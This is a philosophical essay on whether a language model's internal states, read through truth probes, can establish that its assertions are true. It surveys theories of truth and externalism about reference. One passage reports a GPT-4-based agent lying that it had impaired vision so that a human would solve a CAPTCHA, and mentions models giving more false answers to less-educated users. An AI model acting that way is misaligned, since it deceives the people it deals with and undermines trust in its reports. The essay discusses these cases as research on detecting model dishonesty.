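# Can the truth of an AI system's assertions be judged from its internal states alone?

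## The question, and what can be read inside a language model

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time by computing which piece is likely to come next. Much of this text is factual statements, some of them false. Anyone who runs a model on their own machines can copy every number it computes while producing an answer, and researchers have trained simple classifiers on those numbers that often separate true statements from false ones. Whether the numbers inside a model could ever establish that a statement is true is a question for engineers and also for philosophers, who were arguing about truth and reference long before language models existed.

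An assertion is a statement that a model puts forward as true. Philosophers dispute whether models assert anything in the full human sense, but either way we can ask whether a model's statements are true.

### A bridge at noon

Suppose a language model has fixed weights (the numbers set by training) and no internet access. A fixed prompt asks whether the Alder Bridge is open at noon on 14 November 2026, and the model answers that it is. In one possible situation, traffic is crossing the bridge at noon. In another, an inspector found a cracked cable that morning and closed the bridge at eleven. Neither the prompt nor the training text mentions the closure.

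The model computes its answer from the weights and the prompt, which are the same in both situations. So its activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing the text, are the same too, even though its assertion is true in one situation and false in the other.

In practice, two runs of the same prompt can differ slightly. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that the run from input to prediction gives identical results for identical inputs, but a commercial server handles many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers. A bridge closure might increase the batch size if stranded drivers send more requests, but the rounding difference would hardly indicate that the bridge was closed. The example can also assume equal batch sizes.

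*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) distinguishes the world W from the data X that a network receives, and writes α for the observation process that turns W into X. The network computes its activations from the data by some function f₁, so the activations equal f₁(α(W)). If two worlds yield the same data, they yield the same activations whatever f₁ is, so a bigger network could not tell them apart either.

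Three questions tend to run together at this point.

A model's internal states (its weights and activations) *fix the truth* of an assertion if the assertion can't be true in one situation and false in another while the states stay the same. The bridge example shows that they don't fix the truth of assertions about changeable conditions in the world. It resembles the test philosophers use for intrinsic properties, which any exact duplicate of a thing must share. No contrasting pair of situations can be constructed for arithmetic, because a sentence like "sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" is false in every situation. But it is false because of the numbers, and the model's states play no part in that.

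The bridge example doesn't show whether internal states *fix what the assertion means*, because the words are about the same bridge and the same hour in both situations. Testing this would require a different example, such as an identical model in another country whose training text matched word for word but described a different Alder Bridge. The philosopher David Chalmers observes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that, on the most popular theories, the content of a mental state depends partly on the environment, and that this is probably also true of AI systems.

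Whether internal states are *good evidence* that an assertion is true depends on how often assertions made in those states are true. Suppose the bridge is open at noon on 98 days in 100, the training text reflects that, and the model gives the same answer with much the same internal state whichever day the prompt names. Someone who sees that state and judges the assertion true will be right 98 times in 100, and the day of the cracked cable is one of the two errors. If the model's assertions in general are true only 85 times in 100, then seeing this state raises the probability that the assertion is true from 85% to 98%. A single pair of situations is enough to refute the claim that internal states fix truth, but refuting the claim that they are good evidence would require showing that such errors are common, which this example does not do.

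However, the 98 depends on the bridge as well as the model. If the operator began a year of weekday repairs on Monday, the same states in the same model would become bad evidence that day.

### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes the first steps in processing text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with a number. One common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", numbered 359, 71 and 66291. The model then looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. These vectors have hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

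The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the vector for "bat" may start out with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier in the text. The feed-forward part then works on each token's vector separately. Both parts add their results to the vector they started from, so that for any one token

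h(after layer n) = h(before layer n) + attention result + feed-forward result.

Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. Information that one layer adds stays there for later layers to use, unless some layer subtracts it again. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, appends it to the text, and the process starts over. (In the bridge example, assume it always picks the most probable token, so that chance plays no part.)

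The activations are all the vectors the model computes, at every layer and for every token. The vector at the full stop of the sentence about the Alder Bridge may carry information about the whole sentence.

### Weights and the knowledge cutoff

The weights are the numbers that determine what each layer does to a vector. Training on enormous amounts of text adjusts them so that the model assigns higher probability to the token that actually comes next. In further rounds, developers adjust them so that the model favors answers human raters prefer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that the vast majority of providers do not change a model's weights after release.

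Chalmers compares a language model's weights and activations to two kinds of human belief. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep, and a model's counterpart to this standing belief would lie in its weights. The counterpart to a judgment the person is actively making would lie in the model's activations.

A model's weights can reflect little that happened after its training ended. Developers publish this end date as the knowledge cutoff. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines its "reliable" cutoff on the page for *Claude Fable 5.1* as the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September 2026 with a cutoff of June 2026, and Anthropic lists the same cutoff for the newer Fable 5.2. Given the prompt about 14 November, neither model would have any information about that morning unless a search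 tool or a user supplied some. In that case the input would differ between the two situations, and the activations could differ too.

Published training cutoff dates are approximate. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gives February 2025 as the reliable cutoff, while its support page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists July 2025 as the end of the training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* warns that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past the stated date.

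In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured where a model's knowledge ends, using 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts, sorted by the month each fact became public. OpenAI states a cutoff of 16 February 2026 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model's accuracy did not bottom out until the questions about facts published in June. They also asked the model for the quarterly earnings per share of 50 companies. It got 87% right for figures published before its accuracy began to fall, and 31% for those published after it had bottomed out. Some of that drop reflects harder questions, since an older model with no knowledge of either period also did worse on the later ones, but about 47 of the 56 points remain after subtracting the older model's decline. The model still gave answers past its cutoff, and the 31% it got right presumably includes lucky estimates, because an answer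 within five cents or 10% of the true figure counted as correct.

### Linear probes

Activations come without labels, so researchers need a way to find out what information they contain. The simplest is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from the activations. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces linear probes to work by Alain and Bengio on image-recognition networks, and credits Azaria and Mitchell with using such probes in 2023 to predict whether a statement is true.

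Marks and Tegmark (2023) used a typical procedure in *The Geometry of Truth*. They wrote simple statements with known answers, such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" (labelled true) and "The city of Baghdad is in China" (labelled false). They ran each statement through a model from Meta's LLaMA-2 family and saved one vector, h, from the closing punctuation token. They took it from layer 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version. They trained the probe on a random 80% of the statements and tested it on the other 20%, or on a different set of statements.

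The probe itself is a single formula:

p = sigmoid(w·h)

Here w is a list of numbers as long as h. It is part of the probe and separate from the model's own weights. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w until p is near 1 for the true examples and near 0 for the false ones.

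Suppose w has three entries instead of several thousand, with w = (0.8, −0.4, 1.0). A statement with activations h = (2, −1, 0.5) gives 1.6 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 2.5, and its score is sigmoid(2.5), or about 0.92. Another with h = (−1, 0.5, 0.2) gives −0.8 − 0.2 + 0.2 = −0.8, for a score of about 0.31. Geometrically, w is an arrow in the space of activations, and the score measures how far a statement lies along it. If true and false statements separate along such an arrow, researchers call it a truth direction. Marks and Tegmark also tried a cruder method of finding one, which subtracts the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones.

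Suppose the assertion about the Alder Bridge scores 0.92. It scores 0.92 in both situations, since h is the same in both.

The simplest measure of a probe is accuracy, the share of statements whose scores fall on the right side of a chosen threshold. Another common measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case, here a true statement, scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. Suppose three true statements score 0.92, 0.70 and 0.40, and three false ones score 0.60, 0.31 and 0.20. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. With a threshold of 0.5, the same probe classifies only four of the six statements correctly.

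Researchers also use these scores to choose which layer to read. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* picks its layer by AUROC, and *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) finds that accuracy peaks in the middle layers.

A high probe score can still mislead. If most of the false statements in a test set contained the word "never", a classifier that saw only the words would do well without any access to the model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore proposes comparing every probe score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is what some simple part of the input already predicts, and the ceiling is the best prediction possible from the full input. In one experiment, Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies, and probed them for a quantity that the calculation requires. On a new kind of data, the probe's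 score (the share of variance it explained) fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data contained less information about the quantity. The probe recovered about four fifths of the distance between floor and ceiling both times, so the lower score did not indicate a worse representation.

Chalmers points out that training a probe requires the ground truth about the statements in question, which is easy to get for a board game and much harder for realistic subjects. To label a statement about where Sevastopol is, for example, someone had to look up the city's location.

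### True, represented as true, sincerely asserted

Truth is a property of propositions. A proposition is the content of a statement, and the same proposition can be expressed in other words or another language. The proposition that the Alder Bridge is open at noon on 14 November 2026 is true if the bridge is open then, regardless of any model's internal states.

Roughly, a model represents that proposition as true when its internal states carry the information that the bridge is open and its further processing uses that information. Chalmers finds these two conditions, information and use, at the core of many theories of mental content. A system might also represent the proposition without representing it as true, for example as a goal or as a supposition in an if-then argument. Chalmers argues that we can describe a system this way without crediting it with a mind, much as we can say that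 a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees.

Sincerity is agreement between what a model asserts and what it represents as true. An assertion can be sincere or true without being both. The model in the story represents the bridge as open and says so an hour after the closure, so its assertion is sincere but false. Suppose instead that the training text announced roadworks for November, and the model represents the bridge as closed but says "open" because the prompt steers it toward a reassuring answer. If the operator has cancelled the works, the assertion is insincere but true.

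A probe trained on statements labeled true or false might detect truth, or something else that coincides with it in the training examples. Marks and Tegmark say that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed". They also exclude cases of compliance, such as when a user asks for a wrong answer and the model replies that Paris is in Egypt, because the model is not presenting that answer as true.

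Judging truth from a model's internal states is appealing largely because the alternatives are unreliable. Marks and Tegmark note that a model may output a falsehood because it lacks the right information or despite apparently having it. They cite a finding that models gave more false answers when the prompt described a less-educated user, and a case in which an agent built on GPT-4 claimed to be a person with impaired vision so that a human would solve a CAPTCHA for it. That lie was visible in the agent's written reasoning, but Chalmers warns that such reasoning is often an inaccurate record of what happens inside the model.

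Checking assertions against the world avoids these problems where possible. A phone call to the operator would be enough to check the claim about the Alder Bridge, but nobody will call about each of the thousands of assertions a model can produce in an hour. Even for published financial facts, Li and colleagues finish each month's set of checked questions only in the middle or later part of the following month. Earnings that a company has not yet reported cannot be checked yet. By contrast, a trained probe returns its score in about the time the model takes to answer.

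## What theories of truth imply about judging from the inside

A quick score is useful only if what it measures is related to truth, and philosophers disagree about what truth is. The bridge example relied on the assumption that the assertion is true if the bridge is open. But on some theories, a belief is true because it fits with other beliefs, and if a model has anything like beliefs, they could be inside it. So the conclusion that internal states don't fix truth might depend on a convenient choice of theory.

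The main theories of truth agree that, for the most part, the truth of an AI system's assertions cannot be judged from its internal states alone. Their reasons differ, and a few allow limited exceptions.

### The duplicate test

David Lewis (1983), in *Extrinsic Properties*, separates intrinsic properties, such as shape, charge and internal structure, from extrinsic ones, such as being a brother or being in debt. A perfect duplicate of a thing has all its intrinsic properties but can lack its extrinsic ones if its surroundings differ. For example, a perfect copy of a man in debt would have his shape but might not be in debt.

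Some relational properties are intrinsic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) gives the example of having longer legs than arms, a relation between parts of one body that a duplicate would share. Having larger activations at layer 15 than at layer 14 is likewise intrinsic to a model. The relations that matter here are relations to things outside the model.

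We can test whether asserting something true is an intrinsic property by duplicating the model, including its weights, its prompt and the activations it computes. The model asserts something true when traffic is crossing at noon, but its duplicate on the day of the cracked cable does not. Asserting something true is therefore an extrinsic property, at least in general.

The two models can't exist in the same situation, because the bridge can't be both open and closed at noon, so a careful version of the test compares things across possible situations. If the test compared only actual things, a property could pass by accident. For example, if no man weighs 500 kg, then no two duplicates differ in whether they are popular men who weigh 500 kg, even though popularity depends on other people.

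The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of Xanthippe, who became a widow when her husband Socrates died. She gained a new property without anything in her changing, which Peter Geach called a "mere Cambridge" change. In much the same way, the inspector who closes the bridge makes the model's assertion false without changing anything inside the model.

### Correspondence and Tarski's schema

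According to the correspondence theory, a belief or statement is true if it matches the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006) sets out a modern form of the theory, in which propositions and facts both have parts and a structure. The proposition that Ramey sings is true if the world contains a fact that consists of Ramey and the property of singing, in matching positions. The proposition about the bridge would need a fact that consists of the Alder Bridge and the property of being open at noon on 14 November 2026, but no such fact exists on the day of the cracked cable.

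Some philosophers want every truth to have a truthmaker, meaning something in the world that makes it true. The usual principle gives an exact way to ask whether internal states could play this part:

If φ, then there is an x such that, necessarily, if x exists, then φ.

The model's internal states as it answers could be the truthmaker for "the Alder Bridge is open at noon" only if they could not exist while the bridge is closed. But those same states exist on the day the cracked cable closes the bridge, so they are not the truthmaker.

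Nobody has fully explained what it is for a statement to match a fact, and correspondence theorists disagree about whether "the bridge is not closed" needs a negative fact to make it true. But however these problems are solved, the bridge's condition is still outside the model.

The logician Alfred Tarski offered a theory of truth in the 1930s that manages without facts. He required that an adequate theory for a language imply, for every sentence φ in it, that "φ" is true if and only if φ. He then showed how to meet the requirement by building up from the parts of sentences. Adapted to the bridge, a small theory of this kind might run:

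- "The Alder Bridge" refers to the Alder Bridge.
- A thing satisfies "is open at noon" if and only if it is open at noon.
- A sentence that joins a name to a predicate is true if and only if the bearer of the name satisfies the predicate.
- "Not S" is true if and only if S is not true, and "S or T" is true if and only if S is true or T is true.

The last clause is pure calculation. Given the truth values of the simple sentences, a model could work out the truth value of any compound, and "the bridge is open or it is not open" comes out true whatever those values are. For the simple sentence, the other clauses lead to the bridge. (Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently rich language cannot define its own truth is a separate result, about formal limits.)

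Hartry Field objected in 1972 that clauses like the first one don't explain what makes a name refer to its bearer, and he hoped for a causal explanation. His objection is about meaning, and whatever makes the name refer to a particular bridge doesn't determine whether that bridge is open.

### Deflationism and primitivism

Deflationists think philosophers have expected too much of the word "true". Frank Ramsey argued in 1927 that "it is true that Caesar was murdered" means no more than that Caesar was murdered. In Paul Horwich's version, the basic theory of truth is an endless list of trivial statements such as "the proposition that snow is white is true if and only if snow is white". On this view, the word is useful mainly for generalizing, as when someone says "everything the model said this morning was true" instead of repeating each statement.

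The entry for the bridge in Horwich's list reads: the proposition that the Alder Bridge is open at noon is true if and only if the Alder Bridge is open at noon. The right-hand side doesn't mention a speaker or a model, so truth isn't easy to find in activations just because there is so little to it. Candlish and Damnjanovic note in *The Coherence Theory of Truth: Russell's Worst Invention?* that deflationists, including Horwich, sometimes accept that whatever is true is true because of the way the world is.

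Deflationism does affect how to describe a truth direction. If truth has no underlying nature, a probe can't discover one the way chemists discovered the composition of water. It can only find a feature that correlates with truth in its examples, and deflationists can still ask why the two correlate and when they will stop correlating. In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) similarly argues that someone who accepts a thin notion of truth still has to explain why a language model's successes and failures fall into patterns.

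Primitivists also deny that truth has an analysis, but the early ones thought it was a genuine property that is too simple to define. G. E. Moore took this view in 1899 and Bertrand Russell in 1904, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primitivist Theories of Truth*. Russell compared the difference between true and false propositions to that between red and white roses. If truth is a simple quality that we can only recognize, perhaps a probe can learn it from labeled examples, as a child learns red.

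However, Moore and Russell attributed truth to propositions, which they considered non-mental, so on their view truth is not a quality of brain states or of a model's activations. Besides, the truth of the assertion changes between the two days, but whatever the classifier learns to respond to stays the same.

The primitivism entry also distinguishes the property of truth, which all and only true propositions have, from the concept of truth. On a standard view, the concept is something mental that a thinker uses to think that a statement is true. A truth direction could turn out to be a model's counterpart to this concept. If so, the model could still apply it to false statements, as people do when they are wrong.

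### Coherence: whose beliefs count?

On a coherence theory, a proposition is true if it coheres with some specified set of propositions, normally ones that somebody believes. If a model's own representations could serve as that set, a full recording of its internal states would contain everything that determines whether its assertions are true. Someone who could interpret the recording well enough could then judge the assertion about the bridge from the recording alone.

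Coherence has to be more than consistency. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* explains, two propositions can each be consistent with a set and still contradict each other. In the bridge example, the training text doesn't mention the closure, so "the bridge is open at noon" and "the bridge is closed at noon" are both consistent with it. Some coherentists therefore require the set to entail the proposition, and others require the propositions to help explain one another. The model's information makes it very likely that the bridge is open but doesn't entail it, so if that information is the set, neither sentence would be true on the entailment version.

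It is also unclear how coherent a model's representations are. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the probabilities that models give to related propositions. These were rarely exactly coherent, but modest adjustments were generally enough to make them so. Even if that is close enough, coherentists still have to say whose beliefs a proposition must cohere with to be true, and they don't usually choose those of a single speaker.

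Coherence theorists differ on which beliefs a proposition must cohere with to be true. James Young (1995) chooses the largest consistent set of propositions that actual people currently believe. Hilary Putnam (1981) proposed the beliefs that people like us would hold at the limit of inquiry. Some idealists, who thought that reality is something like a collection of beliefs, seem to have meant the beliefs of an omniscient being.

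On the day of the cracked cable, the inspector, the operator's staff and the drivers at the barrier all believe that the bridge is closed. Inquiry would eventually lead to the same belief, and an omniscient being would have known all along. Young's version might have trouble at one minute past eleven, when hardly anyone but the inspector knows. So on these versions the model's assertion is false, or at least its truth depends on what others believe.

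If someone insisted on using the model's set anyway, the best-known objection to coherence theories would apply. In *The Monistic Theory of Truth* (1910), which reprints most of a 1907 paper, Russell argued that false propositions can also form a coherent whole, as they do in a good novel. The false proposition "Bishop Stubbs was hanged for murder" would belong to some such whole, so it would be true if coherence with some set were enough for truth. Russell later made the same point in *The Analysis of Mind*, using the example of a consistent fairy-tale.

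A version is easy to build with two language models, one trained on accurate records of the Alder Bridge and the other on equally orderly but invented records, in which the bridge closed for good in 2019. Each model's assertion about the bridge fits that model's own coherent set, but the two assertions contradict each other.

Coherentists reply that truth is coherence with a set of propositions that people believe, and nobody believes the set in which the bishop hangs. According to the encyclopedia entry, this reply is enough to stop Russell's version of the objection. But it relies on actual believers to rule out the fiction, so it doesn't help someone who counts only a single model's beliefs. If the second model believes anything, it believes the invented records. I can't see how a coherentist can both answer Russell and let one model's states settle truth.

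Harold Joachim, whose book Russell was attacking, instead held that only one whole is complete enough to count as the truth, and that human knowledge never reaches this ideal. A single model's activations would fall even further short. Candlish and Damnjanovic argue that Joachim and his fellow idealist F. H. Bradley never held the coherence theory in its modern sense, and that Russell invented it while attacking them. On their reading, the idealists thought that a judgment could be true only by being identical with reality, which doesn't support judging truth from the contents of a single mind.

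Colin McGinn objects that coherence theories make the world depend on beliefs about it. Suppose the assertion that the bridge is open is true exactly when it coheres with the model's other representations. The assertion is also true exactly when the bridge is open, so the bridge is open exactly when the assertion coheres with those representations. An engineer could then reopen a closed bridge by retraining the model. Coherentists reply that "exactly when" doesn't mean "because". That reply may work for a theory about the beliefs of whole communities, but for a single model even the "exactly when" claim is false, as the cracked cable example shows.

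Two recent papers on language models come close to these ideas. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) defines truthfulness by how well the model's internal knowledge supports a statement. This definition is workable for research on probes, but by that standard the bridge assertion is equally truthful on both days. *Benchmarking graph construction by large language models for coherence-driven inference* (2025) concludes that computing a coherence theory of truth is now feasible. It suggests anchoring the theory to fact by hard-coding propositions that are already conclusively established, but somebody has to establish those propositions by other means.

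Coherence may still be useful as evidence of truth. Brand Blanshard argued in 1939 that because coherence is the test of truth, truth must consist in coherence. Nicholas Rescher replied that a test can be good without being infallible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* mentions a comparison with witnesses in court, whose agreeing testimonies can together support a verdict that no single one would. Their agreement is stronger evidence if they haven't talked to each other. A model's representations all come from the same training, so they may agree because they share an error. The same worry applies to probes that look for consistency among a model's answers.

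### Truth as what inquiry or experience bears out

William James (1907), in *Pragmatism's Conception of Truth*, argued that an idea becomes true as events verify it, and denied that truth is "a stagnant property" of the idea. He imagines being lost and starving in the woods, finding what looks like a cow path, and thinking there is a house at the end of it. Following the path to the house verifies the thought. Similarly, a driver who trusts the model's answer will either cross the bridge or meet a barrier, and either event would happen outside the model.

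James knew that people check very little of what they believe. He wrote that truth lives mostly "on a credit system", in which beliefs pass like banknotes as long as nobody refuses them, though somebody must have verified something directly. He also thought that a mind that recognizes what kind of thing it is dealing with, and acts on that without checking, will be right in ninety-nine cases out of a hundred. The model with its 98 open days in 100 is in a similar position. It relies on observations that other people made and wrote down.

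Reynolds calls this kind of connection to the facts "derivative answerability". People's past corrections shaped the text and the text shaped the model, but new facts cannot affect the output after training. "Live answerability" requires a current connection to the facts, such as a sensor or a search of records. A calibrated instrument and a text-only model can both produce the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". The model does so because such numbers are typical of the genre. The sentence is true under the same conditions in both cases, but only the instrument's reading would change if the amount of lead in the sample changed.

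Critics often accuse James of confusing truth with usefulness. Russell, in *James's Conception of Truth*, objected that on such a view the belief that something exists could be "true" even if the thing doesn't exist. Similarly, a driver's belief in what the model said could count as true if the driver met the barrier, turned down a side street and ran into an old friend. James could partly answer this objection, since he required a belief to fit with earlier truths and to lead eventually to something the senses can check. But even if Russell was right, the truth of the assertion would depend on how believing it worked out for the driver, and the activations don't determine that either.

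Charles Peirce held that true beliefs are those that would remain settled at the end of a long inquiry. An inquiry into the bridge would draw on the operator's log, photographs and the inspector's report, and would settle on "closed". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that pragmatists allow for a kind of correspondence, because scientific inquiry is constrained by a world that is independent of it.

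### Different truths for different subjects

Pluralists such as Crispin Wright and Michael Lynch doubt that one account of truth fits every subject. Lynch treats truth as a role that different properties can fill in different areas. For claims about bridges, the natural candidate is some form of correspondence, so the conclusion is the same as under a correspondence theory.

Other subjects are less clear. Wright finds coherence attractive as an account of truth for mathematics, morality, and claims about what would have happened, such as "if the operator had replaced the cable in October, the bridge would have been open". The philosopher W. V. Quine thought that in ethics, unlike in science, we have only our moral standards to go by. If coherence is the right account of moral truth, a model's internal states could determine whether "the operator was wrong to delay the repair" is true, but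 only if the model's own moral outlook were the one that counted. Two models with different outlooks could then contradict each other and both be right, which is Russell's problem.

### Theorems

If a model asserts that there are infinitely many prime numbers, its assertion is true, and so is the same assertion made by any duplicate of the model in any possible situation. The assertion therefore passes the duplicate test, which might suggest that its truth is intrinsic to the model.

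The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, the property of being such that there is a number. If numbers exist necessarily, everything has this property and duplicates never differ in it, yet it isn't about any particular thing. A property that differs between duplicates is extrinsic, but one that never differs may still not be intrinsic in the ordinary sense. Lewis's other way of drawing the distinction works better here, since it says that a thing has its intrinsic properties in virtue of the way it is itself. The assertion about primes isn't true in virtue of the model's activations, and a model with completely different weights could make the same assertion just as truly.

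Even a necessary truth may be undetectable from a model's internal states. James remarked that the hundredth decimal of π is fixed even if nobody has computed it. If a model without a calculator is asked for the ten-trillionth decimal and answers "7", that answer is either true in every possible situation or false in every one. But unless the model has computed the digit or its training data included it, its activations contain no information about whether the answer is true. A probe could then do no better than to label every such answer false, which would be correct about nine times in ten.

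An engineer could build a detector that computes the digit and compares it with the printed answer. This would work, but the detector wouldn't need the activations.

A model's activations might sometimes contain a correct derivation of a theorem. Someone able to follow it would have the same grounds for believing the theorem as someone reading a written proof. Mathematical intuitionists come closest to placing such truths inside a mind, because they hold that a mathematical statement is made true only by a mental construction that proves it. If a model's processing could count as such a construction, its internal states might make a theorem true. But the construction would have to be a real proof, and a model can represent a faulty derivation as sound.

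### Claims about the model itself

GPT-3 has 96 layers. If GPT-3 asserts that it has 96 layers, what makes the assertion true is part of the model, and any duplicate that says the same about itself is right too. In Lewis's terms, a statement is entirely about a thing if that thing's intrinsic properties settle the statement's truth value. Someone with a complete copy of the model could check GPT-3's assertion by counting the layers.

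Truth in general is still extrinsic. A thing can have an extrinsic property purely because of what it is like in itself. For example, a piece of tin has the extrinsic property of being either made of tin or married, just because it is made of tin.

Many statements that begin with "I" are partly about other things. Lewis counts being the fattest pig as extrinsic because it depends on the other pigs, and "I am the largest model on the market" likewise depends on the other models. Even being alone in the universe is extrinsic, because a duplicate could exist alongside other things. So "no other copy of me is running" also depends on more than the model. "I represent the bridge as open" is harder to classify. Lewis lists thinking of Vienna as extrinsic, and representing the Alder Bridge may be extrinsic too.

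Even when the fact that makes an assertion true is inside the model, the assertion may have come from somewhere else. A model can state how many layers it has because the number appeared in its prompt, without any access to its own structure. Whether models have such access is a question for experiments on self-reports. Judging the assertion requires counting the layers, which a general-purpose truth probe doesn't do.

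If truth consists in fitting a set of people's beliefs, as some coherence theories hold, then the assertion that GPT-3 has 96 layers is true because of what people believe about GPT-3, not because of the layers. Ralph Walker raised a related difficulty in 1989. Coherentists need it to be true that people hold a certain set of beliefs, and this looks like a plain fact about those people. Young replies that there can be such a fact without its being what makes the proposition true. The reply may be consistent, but it leaves an odd result. Coherence theories seemed the most favorable to judging truth from the inside, yet they deny that the layers make the assertion true, even though this is the clearest case in which something inside the system could do so.

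### Knowing as a state of mind

Nobody can know that the bridge is open if it is closed, so a detector that responded only to knowledge would never pick out a falsehood. On the traditional view, knowledge is true belief that meets some further condition, and only the belief is a state of mind. Timothy Williamson argues in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that knowing is itself a state of mind and can't be broken down into belief and other ingredients. If he is right, there is a mental state that guarantees truth, and it might seem that we could look for it in a model's activations.

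Odds of 98 in 100 may be too weak for knowledge. But even if models can know things, and this one knows on the ordinary day that the bridge is open, it doesn't know this on the day of the cracked cable, because the bridge is closed. Its activations are the same on both days, so they don't determine whether it knows. Williamson can accept this even though he counts knowledge as a mental state, because he holds that a person's mental states depend partly on the world around them.

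Philosophers who reject his view say that the mental state is whatever the two days have in common, such as a confident belief. A probe could in principle find that state on both days, even though the belief is false on the second. Many internalists in epistemology hold that whether a thinker is justified depends only on the thinker's intrinsic properties. On that view, the model is also equally justified on both days, despite being wrong on the second.

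The table lists what would make three of GPT-3's assertions true on each theory, and whether that lies inside the model.

| Theory | "The Alder Bridge is open at noon" | "There are infinitely many primes" | "I have 96 layers" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | The bridge's condition: outside | A mathematical fact: outside | The model's structure: inside |
| Tarski's schema | The bridge satisfies "is open at noon": outside | The numbers satisfy the formula: outside | The model satisfies "has 96 layers": inside |
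| Deflationary | The bridge is open: outside | There are infinitely many primes: outside | The model has 96 layers: inside |
| Primitivist | A simple property of a proposition: outside | The same: outside | The same: outside, though counting layers shows whether the proposition has it |
| Coherence | Fit with a community's or ideal set of beliefs: outside | Fit with that set: outside | Fit with that set: outside |
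| Pragmatist | What drivers and inquirers would find: outside | What proof would bear out: outside, unless the model carries out the proof | What inspecting the model would find: inside |
| Pluralist | Probably correspondence: outside | Perhaps coherence: outside | Probably correspondence: inside |

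## Whether internal states determine what a model's words refer to

Every theory in the table assumes that "the Alder Bridge is open at noon" is about a particular bridge. Something has to connect the words to that bridge. If a model's internal states do, an engineer with a complete recording of them could at least work out which bridge the sentence is about. Most philosophers have thought since the 1970s that what is inside a person's head doesn't settle what their words refer to. It is still disputed whether the same holds for language models, and whether their words refer to anything at all.

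### Twin Earth and a second bridge

In 1975 Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that looks exactly like Earth. The liquid in its rivers and taps looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition, which Putnam abbreviated as XYZ. The inhabitants speak what sounds like English and call this liquid "water". Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, explain the case to AI researchers. Its steps are roughly these:

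1. Take an English speaker from a time when nobody knew what water was made of, and a counterpart on Twin Earth with matching beliefs, experiences and habits of speech.
2. The Earth speaker's word "water" refers to H₂O. If this speaker landed on Twin Earth, pointed at a river of XYZ and said "that is water", the statement would be false.
3. By the same reasoning, the counterpart's word refers to XYZ.
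4. So two speakers who match on the inside can refer to different things with the same word.

(A human body is mostly water, so the counterpart can't be an exact duplicate, but a liquid that bodies don't contain would serve as well.)

Mandelkern and Linzen argue that when chemists worked out the composition of water, they discovered something about water and did not change the word's meaning. This answers an objection to the second step, that "water" only came to mean H₂O with that discovery. On their account, the word refers to different substances in the two communities because one has always used it around H₂O and the other around XYZ. Externalism is the view that reference depends partly on a speaker's surroundings or history.

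The bridge example can take the same form. Suppose two countries each have an Alder Bridge, the texts about them happen to match word for word, and a company in each country trains a model on the local text and ends up with the same weights. Both models receive the same prompt and answer that the bridge is open. If externalism applies to them, each model's assertion is about its local bridge. If the cable cracks at the second bridge only, the first model's assertion is true and the second's is false, although their internal states are identical. Both assertions are made on the same day in the same world, whereas the original example needed two possible situations to get this result.

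### Arthritis

In Putnam's case, a difference in chemistry changes what a word refers to. Tyler Burge argued in 1979 that a difference in how other people use a word can have the same effect, and that it can change the content of a speaker's thoughts as well as the meaning of their words.

A patient has had arthritis for years and believes many true things about it, such as that it is painful and common in old age. When their thigh starts to hurt, they tell a doctor that the arthritis has spread there. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only the joints, and the patient accepts the correction. Burge concludes that the patient had a false belief about arthritis.

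Next, Burge imagines the same patient, with the same body and the same history of sensations and remarks, in a community whose doctors use "arthritis" for a wider group of ailments that includes the one in the thigh. Nobody there has the concept of arthritis, so the patient has no beliefs about arthritis. The patient's belief is about the wider group, and it is true. So the belief's content and truth differ between the two cases, although everything inside the patient is the same.

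Some philosophers reply that the patient misunderstood the word and was thinking of the wider group. But the patient gives up the belief instead of telling the doctor "that's not what I meant", which suggests that the belief was about whatever the doctors mean by "arthritis".

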